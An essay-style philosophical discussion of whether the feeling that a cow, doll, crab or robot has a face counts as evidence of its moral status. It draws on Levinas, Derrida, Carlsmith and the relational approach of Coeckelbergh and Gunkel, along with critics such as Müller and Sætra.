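# Does the felt sense that something has a face count as evidence of its moral status?

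## What the sense of a face is, and what it might show

When people meet an animal, an infant, a robot or a doll, they sometimes feel that someone is present and looking back at them. This impression is the sense of a face, and a thing can produce it without having an anatomical face. It usually comes with affection, discomfort at the thought of harming the thing, or something closer to respect. Philosophers disagree about its ethical significance. Some think that responses of this kind help to make a thing matter morally. Others think that they are evidence that the thing already matters. Still others give them no weight and look only at what the thing itself can feel or do.

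A cow in a field beside a footpath stops chewing, lifts its head and stares steadily at a walker across the fence. The walker feels watched. The feeling is mild, even friendly, but it makes throwing a stone at the cow seem like doing something to somebody, in a way that throwing one at the fence post does not.

An old doll with glass eyes can produce a similar but less comfortable feeling. The eyes catch the light and seem to follow anyone who crosses the room. This impression persists even though the owner knows the head is hollow. The owner may still turn the doll to the wall at night, or hesitate to push a thumb into its eye.

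A crab in a restaurant tank is an awkward case. Its eyes sit on stalks and it has no expression that a human can read, and a diner may look at it for some time and feel nothing. But when a hand reaches into the water and the crab backs into a corner with its claws up, there briefly seems to be somebody in the tank. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether there is, and the review article *Animal sentience* treats fish and invertebrates as disputed cases.

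### Soul-seeing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *The stakes of AI moral status*, calls the experience "soul-seeing" and describes it as "a sense of someone as there, present, looking back". His essay is about artificial intelligence, but his examples here are animals: cows staring from across a fence, a bright and alert lizard in a pet shop, and a gorilla in a zoo reaching for a ball, seemingly on purpose. He takes the idea from two earlier writers, who approached it in opposite ways.

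One is Martin Buber, whose *I and Thou* (1923) contrasts two ways of relating to what is around us: as an It, a thing to use or study, and as a Thou, someone we address. Plough's *A Cat Spoke to Me of God* (2024) reprints the passage in which Buber looks into a cat's eyes. The cat's glance lights up under his own, and the cat seems to him to ask whether he is thinking of it and whether it exists in his sight. Then the glance sinks and the cat is a thing among things again; "the bright Thou appeared and was gone". Buber says that this happened to him several times. He also recalls a fragment of mica that once held his attention, but concedes that this event took place only in him, and not between him and the stone. So he allows that some of these experiences have two parties and some have one. He distinguishes the cat from the mica on the grounds that the cat is alive and addresses him through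 its glance, which excludes the doll but doesn't help much with the crab.

The other is the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who was interested in what happens when the experience fails to come. He called this failure "soul-blindness". In *Seeing Souls*, Techio traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that it is hard even to imagine a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when one looks at a wriggling fly. Wittgenstein also thought that our attitude towards our friends comes first, and that we do not normally hold an opinion that they have souls. Cavell added that a person can have all the usual signs in plain view and still not take up that attitude. Techio explains this with a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. A viewer who sees the duck misses the rabbit, although the whole drawing is in view, and more evidence about the drawing would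 not help. For Cavell, the soul-blind person lacks acknowledgment: "your suffering makes a claim upon me", and someone who is certain that I suffer but neither does nor reveals anything in response has not met that claim. *Soul-Blindness, Police Orders and Black Lives Matter* describes soul-blindness more politically, as a failure to see others as human in the ethical sense, even when there is no doubt that they are biologically human.

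"Blindness", though, implies that there is something to miss. In Cavell's central cases there certainly is, because the one who goes unseen is a human being. A person who sees no soul in a doll is not blind to anything. Nobody can yet say whether the diner who is unmoved by the crab is missing something or seeing correctly.

Carlsmith grants that people see souls in many things, including rocks and abstract shapes that they come to see as bullies and victims. He sets aside for now whether they are right, and first asks what soul-seeing "takes itself to see". It might be consciousness, but he is not sure. He thinks someone watching a bat eat a banana may see soul without seeing what it is like to be a bat. Soul-seeing might also be what philosophers call the intentional stance, the habit of explaining a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, but then we would still want to know what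 that stance takes to be there, and he leaves the question open.

Whether the sense of a face is accurate depends on what it is an impression of. Fear is fitting, meaning that it represents its object correctly, when its object is dangerous, and we can say so because we know what fear is about. If the sense of a face is an impression that something can suffer, then it is fitting when that thing can suffer. If it is an impression that something has purposes of its own, it might also be fitting toward a being that feels no pain.

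The impression can also arise without any belief about whether the thing is conscious. Carlsmith describes watching Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, in which a crowd cheers as showmen melt robots in acid. It seemed so obvious to him that the robots mattered that he never questioned it. He noticed only later that the film leaves unclear whether they are conscious.

### Faces and feelings

The question is confusing partly because "face" has at least three meanings here. It can mean the front of a head, with eyes and a mouth. It can mean a pattern that resembles one, as in a rock or the front of a car. It can also mean the presence of someone who can make a claim on us. This is close to how the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas used the word, for a demand made on us before we know anything about the other person. Carlsmith's abstract shapes seem to have a presence without even the pattern of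 a face. A voice on the telephone also has a presence, while a mask on a wall has the pattern with nobody behind it. When people say they could not hurt something "with a face", they usually mean that a face in the first or second sense makes them reluctant, but they justify their reluctance by the third sense, and the difficulty is in justifying that inference.

The feelings also need separating. Carlsmith lists empathy, respect, love and care, and says that they are related and all involve recognising something on the other end, but it may not be the same thing in each case. Affection is often a response to charm, which even a teddy bear can have. It also depends on history, so a person may love one battered toy and feel nothing for an identical one in a shop. Discomfort at harming something is more a response to apparent pain, such as writhing, crying out and pulling away, and it can be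 strong without any affection, as with Wittgenstein's fly. Respect seems to be a response to apparent agency. The gorilla reaching for the ball can prompt respect without being sweet or in distress, because it seems to be trying to do something. A person might feel all three towards a dog, only affection towards a doll, and a little respect but no affection towards the crab with its claws raised. If any of these responses are evidence, they are probably evidence of different things.

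### Moral status

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Others can then have duties to it. A moral patient is any being with moral status, whether or not it can act morally itself. For example, a newborn baby is a moral patient, though nobody would blame it for anything.

The words "for its own sake" exclude reasons that concern someone else. There is an excellent reason not to burn a child's favourite doll, but it concerns the child. Immanuel Kant, on one reading, opposed cruelty to animals because it might make people cruel to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a reason may be a good reason to treat a being as if it had moral status, but does not mean that it has any, since the reason is for somebody else's sake. So even a sound argument for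 being gentle with everything that seems to have a face could leave the moral status of those things undecided.

Many philosophers think moral status depends on having a certain capacity, and the most familiar candidate is sentience. Some writers use that word for any subjective experience, but it is more useful here in its narrower sense, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that any being with such experiences is a proper object of moral concern. He cited Jeremy Bentham, who thought the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

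Sentience is not the only proposed basis for moral status. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in another interview for 80,000 Hours that it might be enough to have desires or to be autonomous, which roughly means being able to direct one's life by rational reflection. He thinks either might be possible without consciousness. He also doubts that consciousness is enough by itself, and gives the example of a simple organism on the sea floor whose only experience is a faint brightness now and then. It is hard to say what anyone could owe it. A "morally relevant capacity" is whatever capacity gives its possessor moral status, whether that is sentience, agency or something else.

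### What a response could do

Suppose the walker feels that someone is there behind the cow's stare. The feeling might have a constitutive role, helping to give the cow its moral status. It might have an evidential role, as a reason to believe that the cow is already a moral patient. Or it might do neither, and only move the walker to leave the cow alone.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine that everyone loses the response overnight. If the response is constitutive, then in the simplest version of that idea the cows now have less moral status than before. If it is evidential, the cows' status is unchanged, but people have lost a source of information about it. If it only ever moved people to act, the cows have lost some protection, but people have lost no knowledge.

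The constitutive idea has other versions besides the simplest one. In *Moral sentimentalism*, an encyclopedia article on theories that tie morality to emotion, Gert (2015) distinguishes theories about which things cause certain attitudes in us from theories about which things merit them. A crab at the bottom of the sea that no one will ever see causes no attitude in anybody, but it might still merit one. The merit view therefore allows the unseen crab to have moral status, but its defenders have to explain what makes a thing merit the response, and the obvious answers, that it can suffer or that it has aims, again appeal to capacities.

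Gert also describes theories that treat our sentiments as detectors, much like our ability to feel heat. People could tell hot from cold long before they knew what heat was. This is the most attractive form of the view that feelings are evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, claims about what moral facts consist in are logically independent of claims about how emotions justify moral beliefs, so a philosopher can accept that feelings detect moral status while denying that they create it.

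If the response is evidence, it could be evidence of a fact or of a value. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) builds its case about AI systems from a normative premise, that some capacity is enough for moral status, and a descriptive premise, that the being in question has that capacity or will have it. The same division works for crabs. When a cook flinches as a crab goes into boiling water, the flinch may register a sign that crabs feel pain, which would support a descriptive premise. It may instead be a reason to accept a normative one, that pain matters even in an animal so small and strange. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* defends a claim of the normative kind against two objections. It holds that emotional experiences involve a perception of value and can therefore give reasons for beliefs about value.

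Sometimes an intuition about a being can be evidence only about what matters morally, not about the being itself. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings with intellectual and moral aims who never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen shares his intuition that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. Chalmers has stipulated all the facts about the Vulcans, so the intuition cannot be evidence of any further fact about them. If it is evidence of anything, it is evidence that something other than feeling matters. Recognizing that a being is conscious also does not guarantee that people will treat it well. Slaveholders, as Carlsmith notes, had no doubt that the people they owned were conscious, and few meat-eaters today would deny that a factory-farmed pig can be in pain.

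Mistakes about moral status can be harmful in either direction. Over-attribution means treating something as having more moral status than it has, and Carlsmith imagines someone who saves two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child. Under-attribution means treating something as having less than it has, and Long and colleagues point to factory farming, animal research and similar industries, which kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates every year.

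The sense that something has a face could lead people to attribute moral status to things that lack it and to overlook things that have it. Certain cues set off the feeling, perhaps large eyes or a gaze that turns to follow, and psychologists have run experiments to identify them. Having a cause doesn't discredit the feeling, since seeing a tree has causes too. The problem arises if the cues can be present without a morally relevant capacity, or the capacity without the cues. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room because the hand responds to how fast it loses heat, not to the object's temperature. Similarly, a doll has eyes because a toymaker put them there, and a crab may be able to suffer without having anything that people respond to as a face. This may not trouble a philosopher who gives the response a constitutive role, but it matters a great deal to anyone who offers the response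 as evidence that a thing can feel or act. If the features that cause the feeling have no connection with any morally relevant capacity, the feeling is no evidence of such a capacity, however sincere, strong or widely shared it is.

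## Levinas on the face as a demand that comes before knowledge

Emmanuel Levinas thought that we cannot check another person's claim on us the way we check a thermometer against boiling water, because the person already has that claim by the time we start checking. "Face" is his word for the way the claim reaches us. He developed the idea in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) and explained it more simply in *Ethics and Infinity* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* lists as a set of radio conversations with Philippe Nemo.

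In the earlier book, the face is the way another person presents himself, "exceeding the idea of the other in me". The later book makes this more concrete, in a passage that the University of Texas' *Levinas Quotations* reproduces. Ordinarily a person is a character in some context, such as a professor at the Sorbonne, a judge, somebody's son, or whatever the passport says. Each description relates him to something else. Levinas writes "You are you" to express that the face has meaning without any of these descriptions.

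Levinas says that nobody sees a face in this sense. He held that we have missed the face once we attend to the colour of the eyes. Cervato (2024) discusses this remark in *Without Asking*. An optician can study an iris for several minutes and see only an iris, until the patient asks whether she is going blind.

For Levinas, the face therefore needn't be on the front of a head. Larios (2020), in *Expressive Vulnerabilities*, quotes his remark that "a hand or a curve of the shoulder" can express as the face does. But Waldenfels, in *Levinas and the face of the other*, stresses that Levinas means the hungry, suffering, working human being, whose otherness does not lie behind the surface we see and touch.

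For Levinas, the face expresses vulnerability and a command: "you shall not commit murder." In *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he adds that the face also asks me not to let the other person die alone. The command cannot physically prevent murder, which Levinas knew was common. Its resistance is ethical, meaning that a killer can succeed and still have violated something that had a claim on him. No one can escape the claim by ignoring it, because, as Waldenfels points out, disregarding a face is also a response to it, as when a man steps over a beggar.

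### Why ethics comes first

Levinas rarely sets out premises and conclusions, but *Totality and Infinity* contains a line of reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. To know a thing is to bring it under ideas that I already have. Seeing and touching do something similar, since they turn what is there into a content for me, which I can compare with other things, use or put away.
2. Another person does not fit inside any such idea. I can describe a woman as a nurse, a neighbour and a bad driver, but if I tell her so, she hears the description and can dispute it. The person I am talking to always exceeds the person I am talking about.
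3. When I ask what something is, I ask somebody. The one who is to answer "has long already presented himself", as Levinas puts it, before the question begins. Inquiry goes on among people who already address one another.
4. To be addressed is to have my freedom put in question. Whatever I do next, including nothing, is a reply to someone, and I am answerable for it.
5. Obligation is therefore a condition of inquiry, and it can't wait for the results.

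"Before" means that knowledge depends on ethics in a way that ethics does not depend on knowledge, not that ethics comes earlier in a child's development. When an interviewer suggested that ethics might have to be derived from an account of what exists, Levinas replied that the relation to the other person is at least as basic as any such account.

The third step is plausible, but the fourth needs more support than Levinas gives it. A swindler needs a listener, but it doesn't follow that he owes that listener anything. Levinas would reply that lying works only because speech carries a kind of word of honour, which the liar exploits. That may be right, but it establishes only a duty of truthfulness, not the prohibition on murder, let alone the unlimited responsibility that he also finds in the face. To go further, he relies on description and hopes that his readers will recognise what he describes.

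If the argument works, it changes the problem of other minds, which is how I can know that anyone else has experiences when all I observe is behaviour. A familiar answer reasons by analogy. I cry out when I am in pain, and this man is crying out, so he is probably in pain and I should help him. Levinas puts the obligation at the start of this reasoning instead of the end. He also denies that the face gives me access to another mind. De Villiers (2020), in *Thinking-of-the-Animal-Other with Emmanuel Levinas*, quotes him saying that it does not disclose "an inward world previously closed". The other person's mind stays hidden, and he remains free to lie to me. If I could know him completely, he would be just another object of my knowledge. Ethics therefore depends on other minds being hidden, which the familiar answer treats as an obstacle. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*,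 adopt this reversal for their own account of moral status.

This doesn't refute a sceptic about other minds, but it does show that something is wrong with a passer-by who sees a stranger collapse and wants to settle whether the stranger is a conscious being before calling an ambulance. But the example is persuasive because nobody seriously doubts that the stranger is someone. With the crab in the restaurant tank, people doubt whether anyone is there to address them, and the third step of the argument assumes that someone is.

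### What this offers people who trust the feeling

Levinas would object to the argument "I feel that it has a face, therefore it has moral status" both because it starts from a state of mine and because it ends by classifying a thing. The philosopher Diane Perpich, whom Larios quotes, says that the face makes it possible to value anything, but neither creates a value nor recognises one. So the Levinasian face has neither a constitutive nor an evidential role in the senses used so far. Levinas does call it "the evidence that makes evidence possible", but he is comparing it to God's truthfulness, which Descartes thought guarantees our clear ideas. He isn't proposing the face as a clue from which to infer a mind.

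This view partly supports the walker who won't throw a stone at the cow. The walker doesn't need a theory of consciousness before holding back, or proof that the cow is like a human being. De Villiers uses the point about likeness against the legal scholar Gary Francione, who argues that animals should count as persons because at least some of them have the characteristics we associate with personhood. De Villiers thinks that if we include others in ethics because they resemble us, we have already failed to meet them as other.

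But this support does not extend to the feeling. Affection and discomfort are my own states, and I might lack them. If I pass a starving man and feel nothing, I owe him the same as if I had wept. A thing can also move me deeply without making a demand on me. Levinas writes that art gives things a façade, and that a beautiful thing "captivates by its grace as by magic, but does not reveal itself". This fits the doll with the glass eyes rather well. Its owner may be unable to put a thumb in its eye and, on Levinas's account, may still be dealing with a façade.

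His later book, *Otherwise than Being* (1974), complicates this account by giving the body's sensitivity a much larger part. On Cervato's reading, responsibility there begins when another being affects me, touching or wounding me before I have represented it to myself. That brings Levinas closer to those who trust the feeling that something has a face. It also makes it more urgent to know who can affect me in this way, and Cervato thinks Levinas's answer nearly always depends on the human face.

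### Bobby and the snake

Levinas wrote little about animals. The best-known exception is a short essay, "The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights" (1975), about his time as a prisoner of war in Nazi Germany, where he belonged to a forestry unit of seventy Jewish prisoners. Their French uniforms protected them from the worst violence, but Levinas writes that the free people who gave them orders, and the women and children who passed by, "stripped us of our human skin". About halfway through his captivity, a stray dog appeared, and the prisoners named him Bobby. He lived in a wild patch near the camp, turned up at morning assembly, and was waiting when the men came back from work, jumping and barking with delight. "For him," Levinas writes, "there was no doubt that we were men." The guards chased the dog away after a few weeks.

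Levinas calls the dog Bobby "the last Kantian in Nazi Germany", but immediately takes most of that back by adding that Bobby lacks the brain "to universalise maxims and drives". Kant asked moral agents to test whether everyone could act on the principle they were following, and a dog can't perform this test.

The story is about a dog recognising men, and Levinas does not ask what the men owed the dog. Guenther (2007) similarly complains in *Le flair animal* that Bobby has no ethical life beyond bearing witness to humanity when human beings have failed to. Still, the story illustrates Levinas's belief that the demand of the face comes before knowledge. The villagers had every fact they needed about the prisoners and treated them as less than human, much like the soul-blind people in Cavell, while an animal with no concept of humanity greeted them properly. The story is weaker as proof that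 Bobby could discern anything, since a friendly dog might have greeted the guards just as happily.

Matthew Calarco finds more significance in the episode. Levinas held that animal life is a struggle to survive, and that only among humans can another's life matter more than one's own. Yet Calarco points out in *Zoographies* (2008) that Bobby was struggling to survive himself when he broke off to welcome men who probably had nothing to give him. Schroeder, in *What Is the Trace of the Original Face?*, warns against building much on the episode. It interrupts a philosophy that is otherwise about relations between humans, and Schroeder thinks this doesn't justify reading animals into the rest.

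In 1986 three graduate students from the University of Warwick interviewed Levinas in Paris and asked him whether animals have a face. Atterton and Wright reprint the interview, "The Paradox of Morality", in *Face to Face with Animals*. Levinas said, with a dog in mind, that one "cannot entirely refuse the face of an animal". But he said that the human face is completely different, and that we discover the animal's face "only afterwards". He was less sure about other species. "I don't know if a snake has a face," he said, adding that the question would need a more specific analysis. He also said that the ethical extends to all living beings.

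These answers conflate the question of how we come to find a face in anything with the question of which things have one. Levinas might be right that we learn to find a face from human beings, but that wouldn't tell us whether a snake has one. Similarly, sheep can be counted even though people learn to count on their fingers.

His remark about putting another's life before one's own doesn't help either, because it concerns who can act morally, not who is a moral patient. John Llewelyn reads Levinas as saying that I can have responsibilities only towards beings capable of having them. That would exclude the snake, but it would also make it hard to explain our responsibilities towards a newborn baby. Larios rejects the part of this reading that requires reason. He argues that what Levinas calls language begins with the bare expression of a mortal being's vulnerability, which can come from anywhere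 on its body. On this view, the crab backing into the corner of its tank may well have a face, but the doll does not, because it cannot die. This result is attractive, but it seems to make mortality the qualification for having a face, and Larios himself says that no quality can settle in advance who the other is.

### Derrida's cat

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida thought that Levinas's hesitation over animals damaged his whole ethics. Derrida (2002), in *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)*, describes his embarrassment at standing naked under his cat's gaze. He insists that the cat is real, not a symbol. Chrulew (2006), in *Feline Divinanimality*, notes that Derrida connects the scene with Genesis, where Adam names the animals while God looks on. In Derrida's scene, the animal does the looking instead of the man.

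He accuses a line of philosophers from Descartes to Levinas of leaving that experience out. They wrote about people looking at animals but never considered that animals look back. The charge is fair against Levinas, who wrote so much about the look of the other. Martin Buber had already been willing to say Thou to a cat, and Waldenfels wonders why Levinas, who borrowed much from Buber's tradition, left out animals and plants.

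Derrida also asks whether, if I am responsible to the other because he is other, "isn't the animal more other still"? This objection treats otherness as a matter of degree, and by that measure a stone would have a stronger claim on me than a cat. Levinas had already ruled out the comparison in 1961, when he wrote that the otherness of the other person does not depend on any quality that distinguishes him from me. It therefore isn't the kind of difference that separates one species from another.

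But if no quality makes the other person other, then being human doesn't either, and Levinas has no principled reason to stop at human beings. De Villiers makes the same point about the snake. Levinas says that the face precedes all analysis, so he cannot consistently ask for more analysis before deciding whether a snake has one.

Calarco accepts that anything might take on a face, since nobody can say beforehand where one will appear. He concludes that we should adopt a form of ethical consideration with "no a priori constraints or boundaries", which he describes as agnostic. He claims that no one is entitled to exclude dolls, crabs or pieces of mica before meeting them, not that they all have moral status or that everyone who senses a face in one of them is right. This is hard to fault as advice about attention, but it is less helpful to someone who has met the crab, looked at it carefully,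 and still doesn't know whether it has moral status.

### Can anyone be wrong about a face?

If anything might have a face, and no quality decides whether it does, it is hard to see how anyone could be mistaken about one. Levinas says that the presentation of a face is not true, because whatever is true could also have been false. Read literally, this rules out a false face, but he can still allow that people think they have met a face when they have not. Similarly, nobody can know something false, yet people are often wrong about whether they know something. The doll's owner would then have met no face, and only felt as if there were one.

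But the owner can't tell this from the feeling, and Levinas has ruled out the obvious check, which is to ask what the doll is and what it can do. The same difficulty arises when people miss a face. It seems clear that the villagers missed the prisoners' faces, but we say so with confidence because we know that the prisoners were people. We have no such knowledge about the snake, as Levinas admitted. His "I don't know" is hard to understand unless there was something to find out.

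Levinas's best reply begins with what he calls the third party. Besides the person I face, there is always someone else with a claim on me, so I have to compare the two and ask who needs what. Responsibility therefore requires justice, institutions and factual inquiry. Carlsmith's rescuer, who saves the teddy bears and not the child, has made a mistake about justice that anyone can point out. Perpich uses this reply to defend Levinas on animals. She argues that even if a dog or a snake is secondary in explaining how ethics begins, it need not be secondary when we decide whose interests to protect.

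A Levinasian can add that demanding a test in advance has a bad history. The people around the prisoners in the forestry unit had decided beforehand who counted. Perpich (2025), in *Ethics as the Task of Being Human*, says that Levinas gives no rule or algorithm for ethical norms and sees ethics as a task we have to keep taking up again. Any finding that something has no face would therefore be provisional, and we would have to be ready to hear that we were wrong.

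Levinas's account answers the worry that we miss faces better than the worry that we imagine them. It gives the diner who feels nothing in front of the crab a reason not to treat that lack of feeling as settling the question. But if the diner then asks whether the crab has a claim that could compete with anyone else's, Levinas can only refer him to the inquiry that justice requires, and he never says what the diner should look for there. The natural first question is whether crabs feel pain.

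## The view that moral status arises from how we relate to a thing

In *Facing Animals*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, a philosopher and a communication scholar who both draw on Levinas, observe that people's treatment of animals hardly follows their beliefs about what animals can feel. Most people accept that pigs feel pain and eat them anyway, yet they treat dogs and cats as friends or even as children, for reasons that have little to do with biology. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think we should first ask how some animals come to count as someone while others do not, rather than tell people to be more consistent. They think the answer depends on the relations between people and animals.

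On this view, an animal's moral status arises from how people live with it, talk about it and respond to it, rather than existing beforehand for people to notice or overlook. Our responses therefore help constitute that status, but the passing feeling that someone is there is only one of them. Names, laws, buildings and habits of speech also matter.

### The reasoning they reject

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out what they call the "properties approach" in three lines, which amount to this:

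1. Having a certain property is enough for moral status.
2. This being has that property.
3. This being therefore has moral status.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer bases moral status on the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, bases it on being a "subject-of-a-life", a creature that has wants, beliefs and feelings and whose life matters to it. They disagree about much else, but both ask what an animal is before they conclude how to treat it.

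The second line is hard to establish for a crab, because nobody can observe suffering directly. A lobster may make a sound when a cook drops it into boiling water, but the sound could express pain or be a reflex. A biologist can look for a nervous system, but someone then has to decide how complex it must be. Even with brain scans, we still have to infer an experience from outward evidence. This worry continues to motivate new work, such as *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a relational framework for people's dealings with AI systems and also traces the difficulty to what we can know.

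Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also object that the properties approach makes human beings the measure of moral status. Singer knows from the human case that suffering is bad, and looks for the same thing, or something close to it, in other animals. A creature then counts morally by being enough like us. If a crab mattered in some way that had no human counterpart, we would never discover that by this method.

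They also deny that the inquiry is morally neutral. When we decide who is sentient, we decide who belongs to the moral community, and we usually do this before we think ethics has begun. They borrow an example from the conservationist Aldo Leopold. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls, and this raised no question of right and wrong because the girls were property. Most of us inherit such decisions instead of making them. A child whose family eats one animal and keeps another as a pet may not wonder why for years.

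This last objection is a good one, and people who base moral status on a capacity should admit that their predecessors often chose one to suit themselves. The objection about knowledge gives us reason to be cautious about the crab and to study it further, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about the crab for us to get wrong.

### How a pig gets a face

*Facing Animals* asks under what conditions an animal can take on a face. It avoids asking whether an animal has one, because that would turn the face into one more property to check for. Having a name is one such condition. Farming families often forbid their children to name piglets that are going to slaughter, because nobody wants to eat a piglet once it has become Wilbur. The piglet has gone from being a "what" to being a "who". The process can also be reversed, including with people. The Nazis replaced the names of Jewish prisoners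 in concentration camps with numbers, as part of the dehumanisation that made killing them possible.

Ordinary vocabulary has similar effects without anyone intending them. English, for example, has different words for a pig and its meat, pork. Where an animal lives also matters. A pet lives indoors with people, while the animals in the barn are there for use. Workers on an industrial farm have almost no chance to get to know an animal. Even if the manager is careful and responsible, the buildings and routines keep the relation impersonal.

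This account convincingly explains why people respond as they do, and it fits the restaurant, where the menu prices the crabs by weight and the diner has come to eat. If his daughter kept the same crab in an aquarium and gave it a name, he would probably find it much easier to see it as somebody.

But the crab would have the same nervous system in both places. Has the name changed its moral status, or only the diner's willingness to recognise it? *Facing Animals* can be read either way. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that their analysis does not by itself imply that people should treat farm animals more personally. But they also say that an Indian measure declaring dolphins to be non-human persons changes the dolphins' moral status.

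By 2025, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh had committed themselves to the bolder claim that "we have had things backward". They argue that people first treat certain beings as socially significant and then "find" in them the properties that justify this treatment. Coeckelbergh adds that declaring a being's moral status helps to create that status, much as a registrar's words make two people married.

This view has some appeal. Parents talk to a newborn, and may have named it months earlier, without first establishing what it can feel. Human practices also create real things, such as marriages, debts and citizenship. If moral status were like citizenship, we could not discover whether crabs have it by studying their nerves, just as we cannot discover a man's nationality by testing his blood.

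### Müller's pencil

The philosopher Vincent Müller tried to pin down the argument. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, uses "feel responsibility towards" as shorthand for the responses that are supposed to make something a moral patient. His reconstruction, applied to robots, goes like this:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
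3. Robots therefore have moral status.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true for many people. But Müller likes nice pencils, treats them with care and expects other people to do the same, so he feels responsibility towards them in the relevant sense. If "pencils" replaces "robots", the same reasoning implies that pencils have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. Since the argument is valid and the second premise is true of him and his pencils, the first premise must be false.

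A relationist will object that moral status doesn't depend on one person's attachment to pencils. Müller therefore changes "I" to "we" and imagines a society of pencil-worshippers. Its members can demand that visitors treat their pencils and customs with respect, but they can't demand that visitors believe pencils are moral patients. Nor would we conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. Müller also tries adding that people must want to feel this responsibility after thinking it over, but a thoughtful pencil-worshipper may well want to feel it.

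His broader objection is that if responding to something as a moral patient makes it one, nobody can respond wrongly and no society can improve its views. Anyone who wondered about the moral status of crabs could settle the question by finding out what people had decided. Advocates for robots would also have no answer to a person who said that robots have no moral status for him.

*Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (Sætra, 2021) makes a similar point with the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, and with a child's security blanket. If we accept people's own reports of their relationships, both objects may have moral status. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which relationships count, and will need criteria for doing so. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* credits the philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas with arguments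 of this general kind, which object to undemanding accounts of moral status because those accounts grant it to standard examples of things that have none.

### Pluralism and social facts

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to Müller and Mosakas that their own position is pluralist, not relativist in the "anything goes" sense. They take the distinction from Charles Ess, who describes pluralism as shared norms that cultures interpret differently. For example, one people burns its dead and another buries them, but both follow the norm of honouring the dead.

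But the example works only because both peoples share a norm. A pluralist about crabs would need one too, perhaps that nobody should casually hurt a creature that can be hurt, which depends on a property, the capacity to be hurt. Barrow raises a more general objection in *Thinking unwise*. Pluralists normally accept several basic values, but Gunkel refuses to fix any before the encounter. If he supplied a value to guide us, he would be relying on the kind of criterion he rejects, but without one he can't say which of two conflicting responses is better. Barrow also repeats Mosakas's complaint that Gunkel appeals to pluralism mainly by citing other people who believe in it.

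The rhetorician Robert Scott, cited in 2025, thought that relativism means having to establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. A society might set its traffic laws this way, but those whose moral status is in doubt are often absent when the others agree. A crab can't take part in the cooperation, and Odysseus's slave girls would not have had a say.

Coeckelbergh has a better reply. He says that once people have established a moral status through their words and dealings, it becomes a social fact. It then has some stability and does not depend on what any individual believes or wants. A community's language also limits what its members can sensibly say about who has moral status.

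This answers the original pencil example. Müller can't make his pencils into moral patients by himself, any more than he can turn a button into a coin. It also shows that his charge is too strong for individuals. A guest who cooks the family's pet rabbit is mistaken about its place in that household, and everyone there can correct him.

The society of pencil-worshippers is harder to dismiss, because there the status of pencils is a social fact. Odysseus's household raises the same problem in a much more serious form. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel offered the hanging of the slave girls as an example of what exclusion can do, but it was a social fact, as stable as any, that the girls were property. If moral status simply is the social fact, Odysseus made no mistake about theirs. The limits set by language make this worse, because the sentence "Odysseus has wronged these girls" may have made no sense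 in that household.

As a relationist could point out, we condemn Odysseus from within our own relations and practices, which differ from his. But if moral status arises from those relations and practices, then we and Odysseus merely live differently, and the first people to oppose slavery were wrong about the moral status of slaves until enough others agreed with them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh clearly want to criticise exclusion and abuse, and for that they need something that the excluders got wrong. The obvious candidate is that the girls could suffer and had lives of their own to lose.

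Researchers have recently looked for a standard for telling good relations from bad ones. De Ruiter (2025), in *Dangerous liaisons*, argues that our ways of morally relating to others are often mistaken, and that social AI increases the risk because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. She concludes that we need further normative grounds for deciding which relations properly confer moral status. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, propose the continuity of a relation as the standard. If that means only that the relation lasts, a teddy bear someone has kept for years would meet the standard better than a crab they first saw this morning.

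### Do properties come back in?

Sætra argues that the relational view is a disguised version of the properties approach, because our relations with things depend largely on their properties. People bond with social robots because designers have given the robots features that encourage bonding. He uses Paro, a robotic seal, to set up a dilemma. If actual interaction creates the responsibilities, then I have them towards the Paro I have grown fond of but not towards other Paros. If the potential for a relationship is enough, every Paro qualifies, but it does so because of a property, that people can form relationships with it.

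In a 2025 article that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, Abootaleb Safdari likewise calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" and argues that it risks slipping back into the approach it was meant to replace. They also quote Sven Nyholm, who is more sympathetic. Nyholm agrees that people don't usually start with a neutral list of someone's properties and reason their way to moral consideration. But he thinks properties, especially mental ones, still matter when we ask which treatment is appropriate.

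They reply that they never wanted to do without properties. Coeckelbergh had already explained in *Towards a social-relational approach* that we don't need certain knowledge of what a thing is really like, and that what matters is how its features appear to us within a particular relation and the society around it. The 2025 chapter supports this with Kant's idea that we never have access to a thing as it is in itself. It then turns Sætra's accusation back on the properties approach. People project properties onto others to justify decisions they have already made, they argue, so the properties approach was itself relationalism in disguise.

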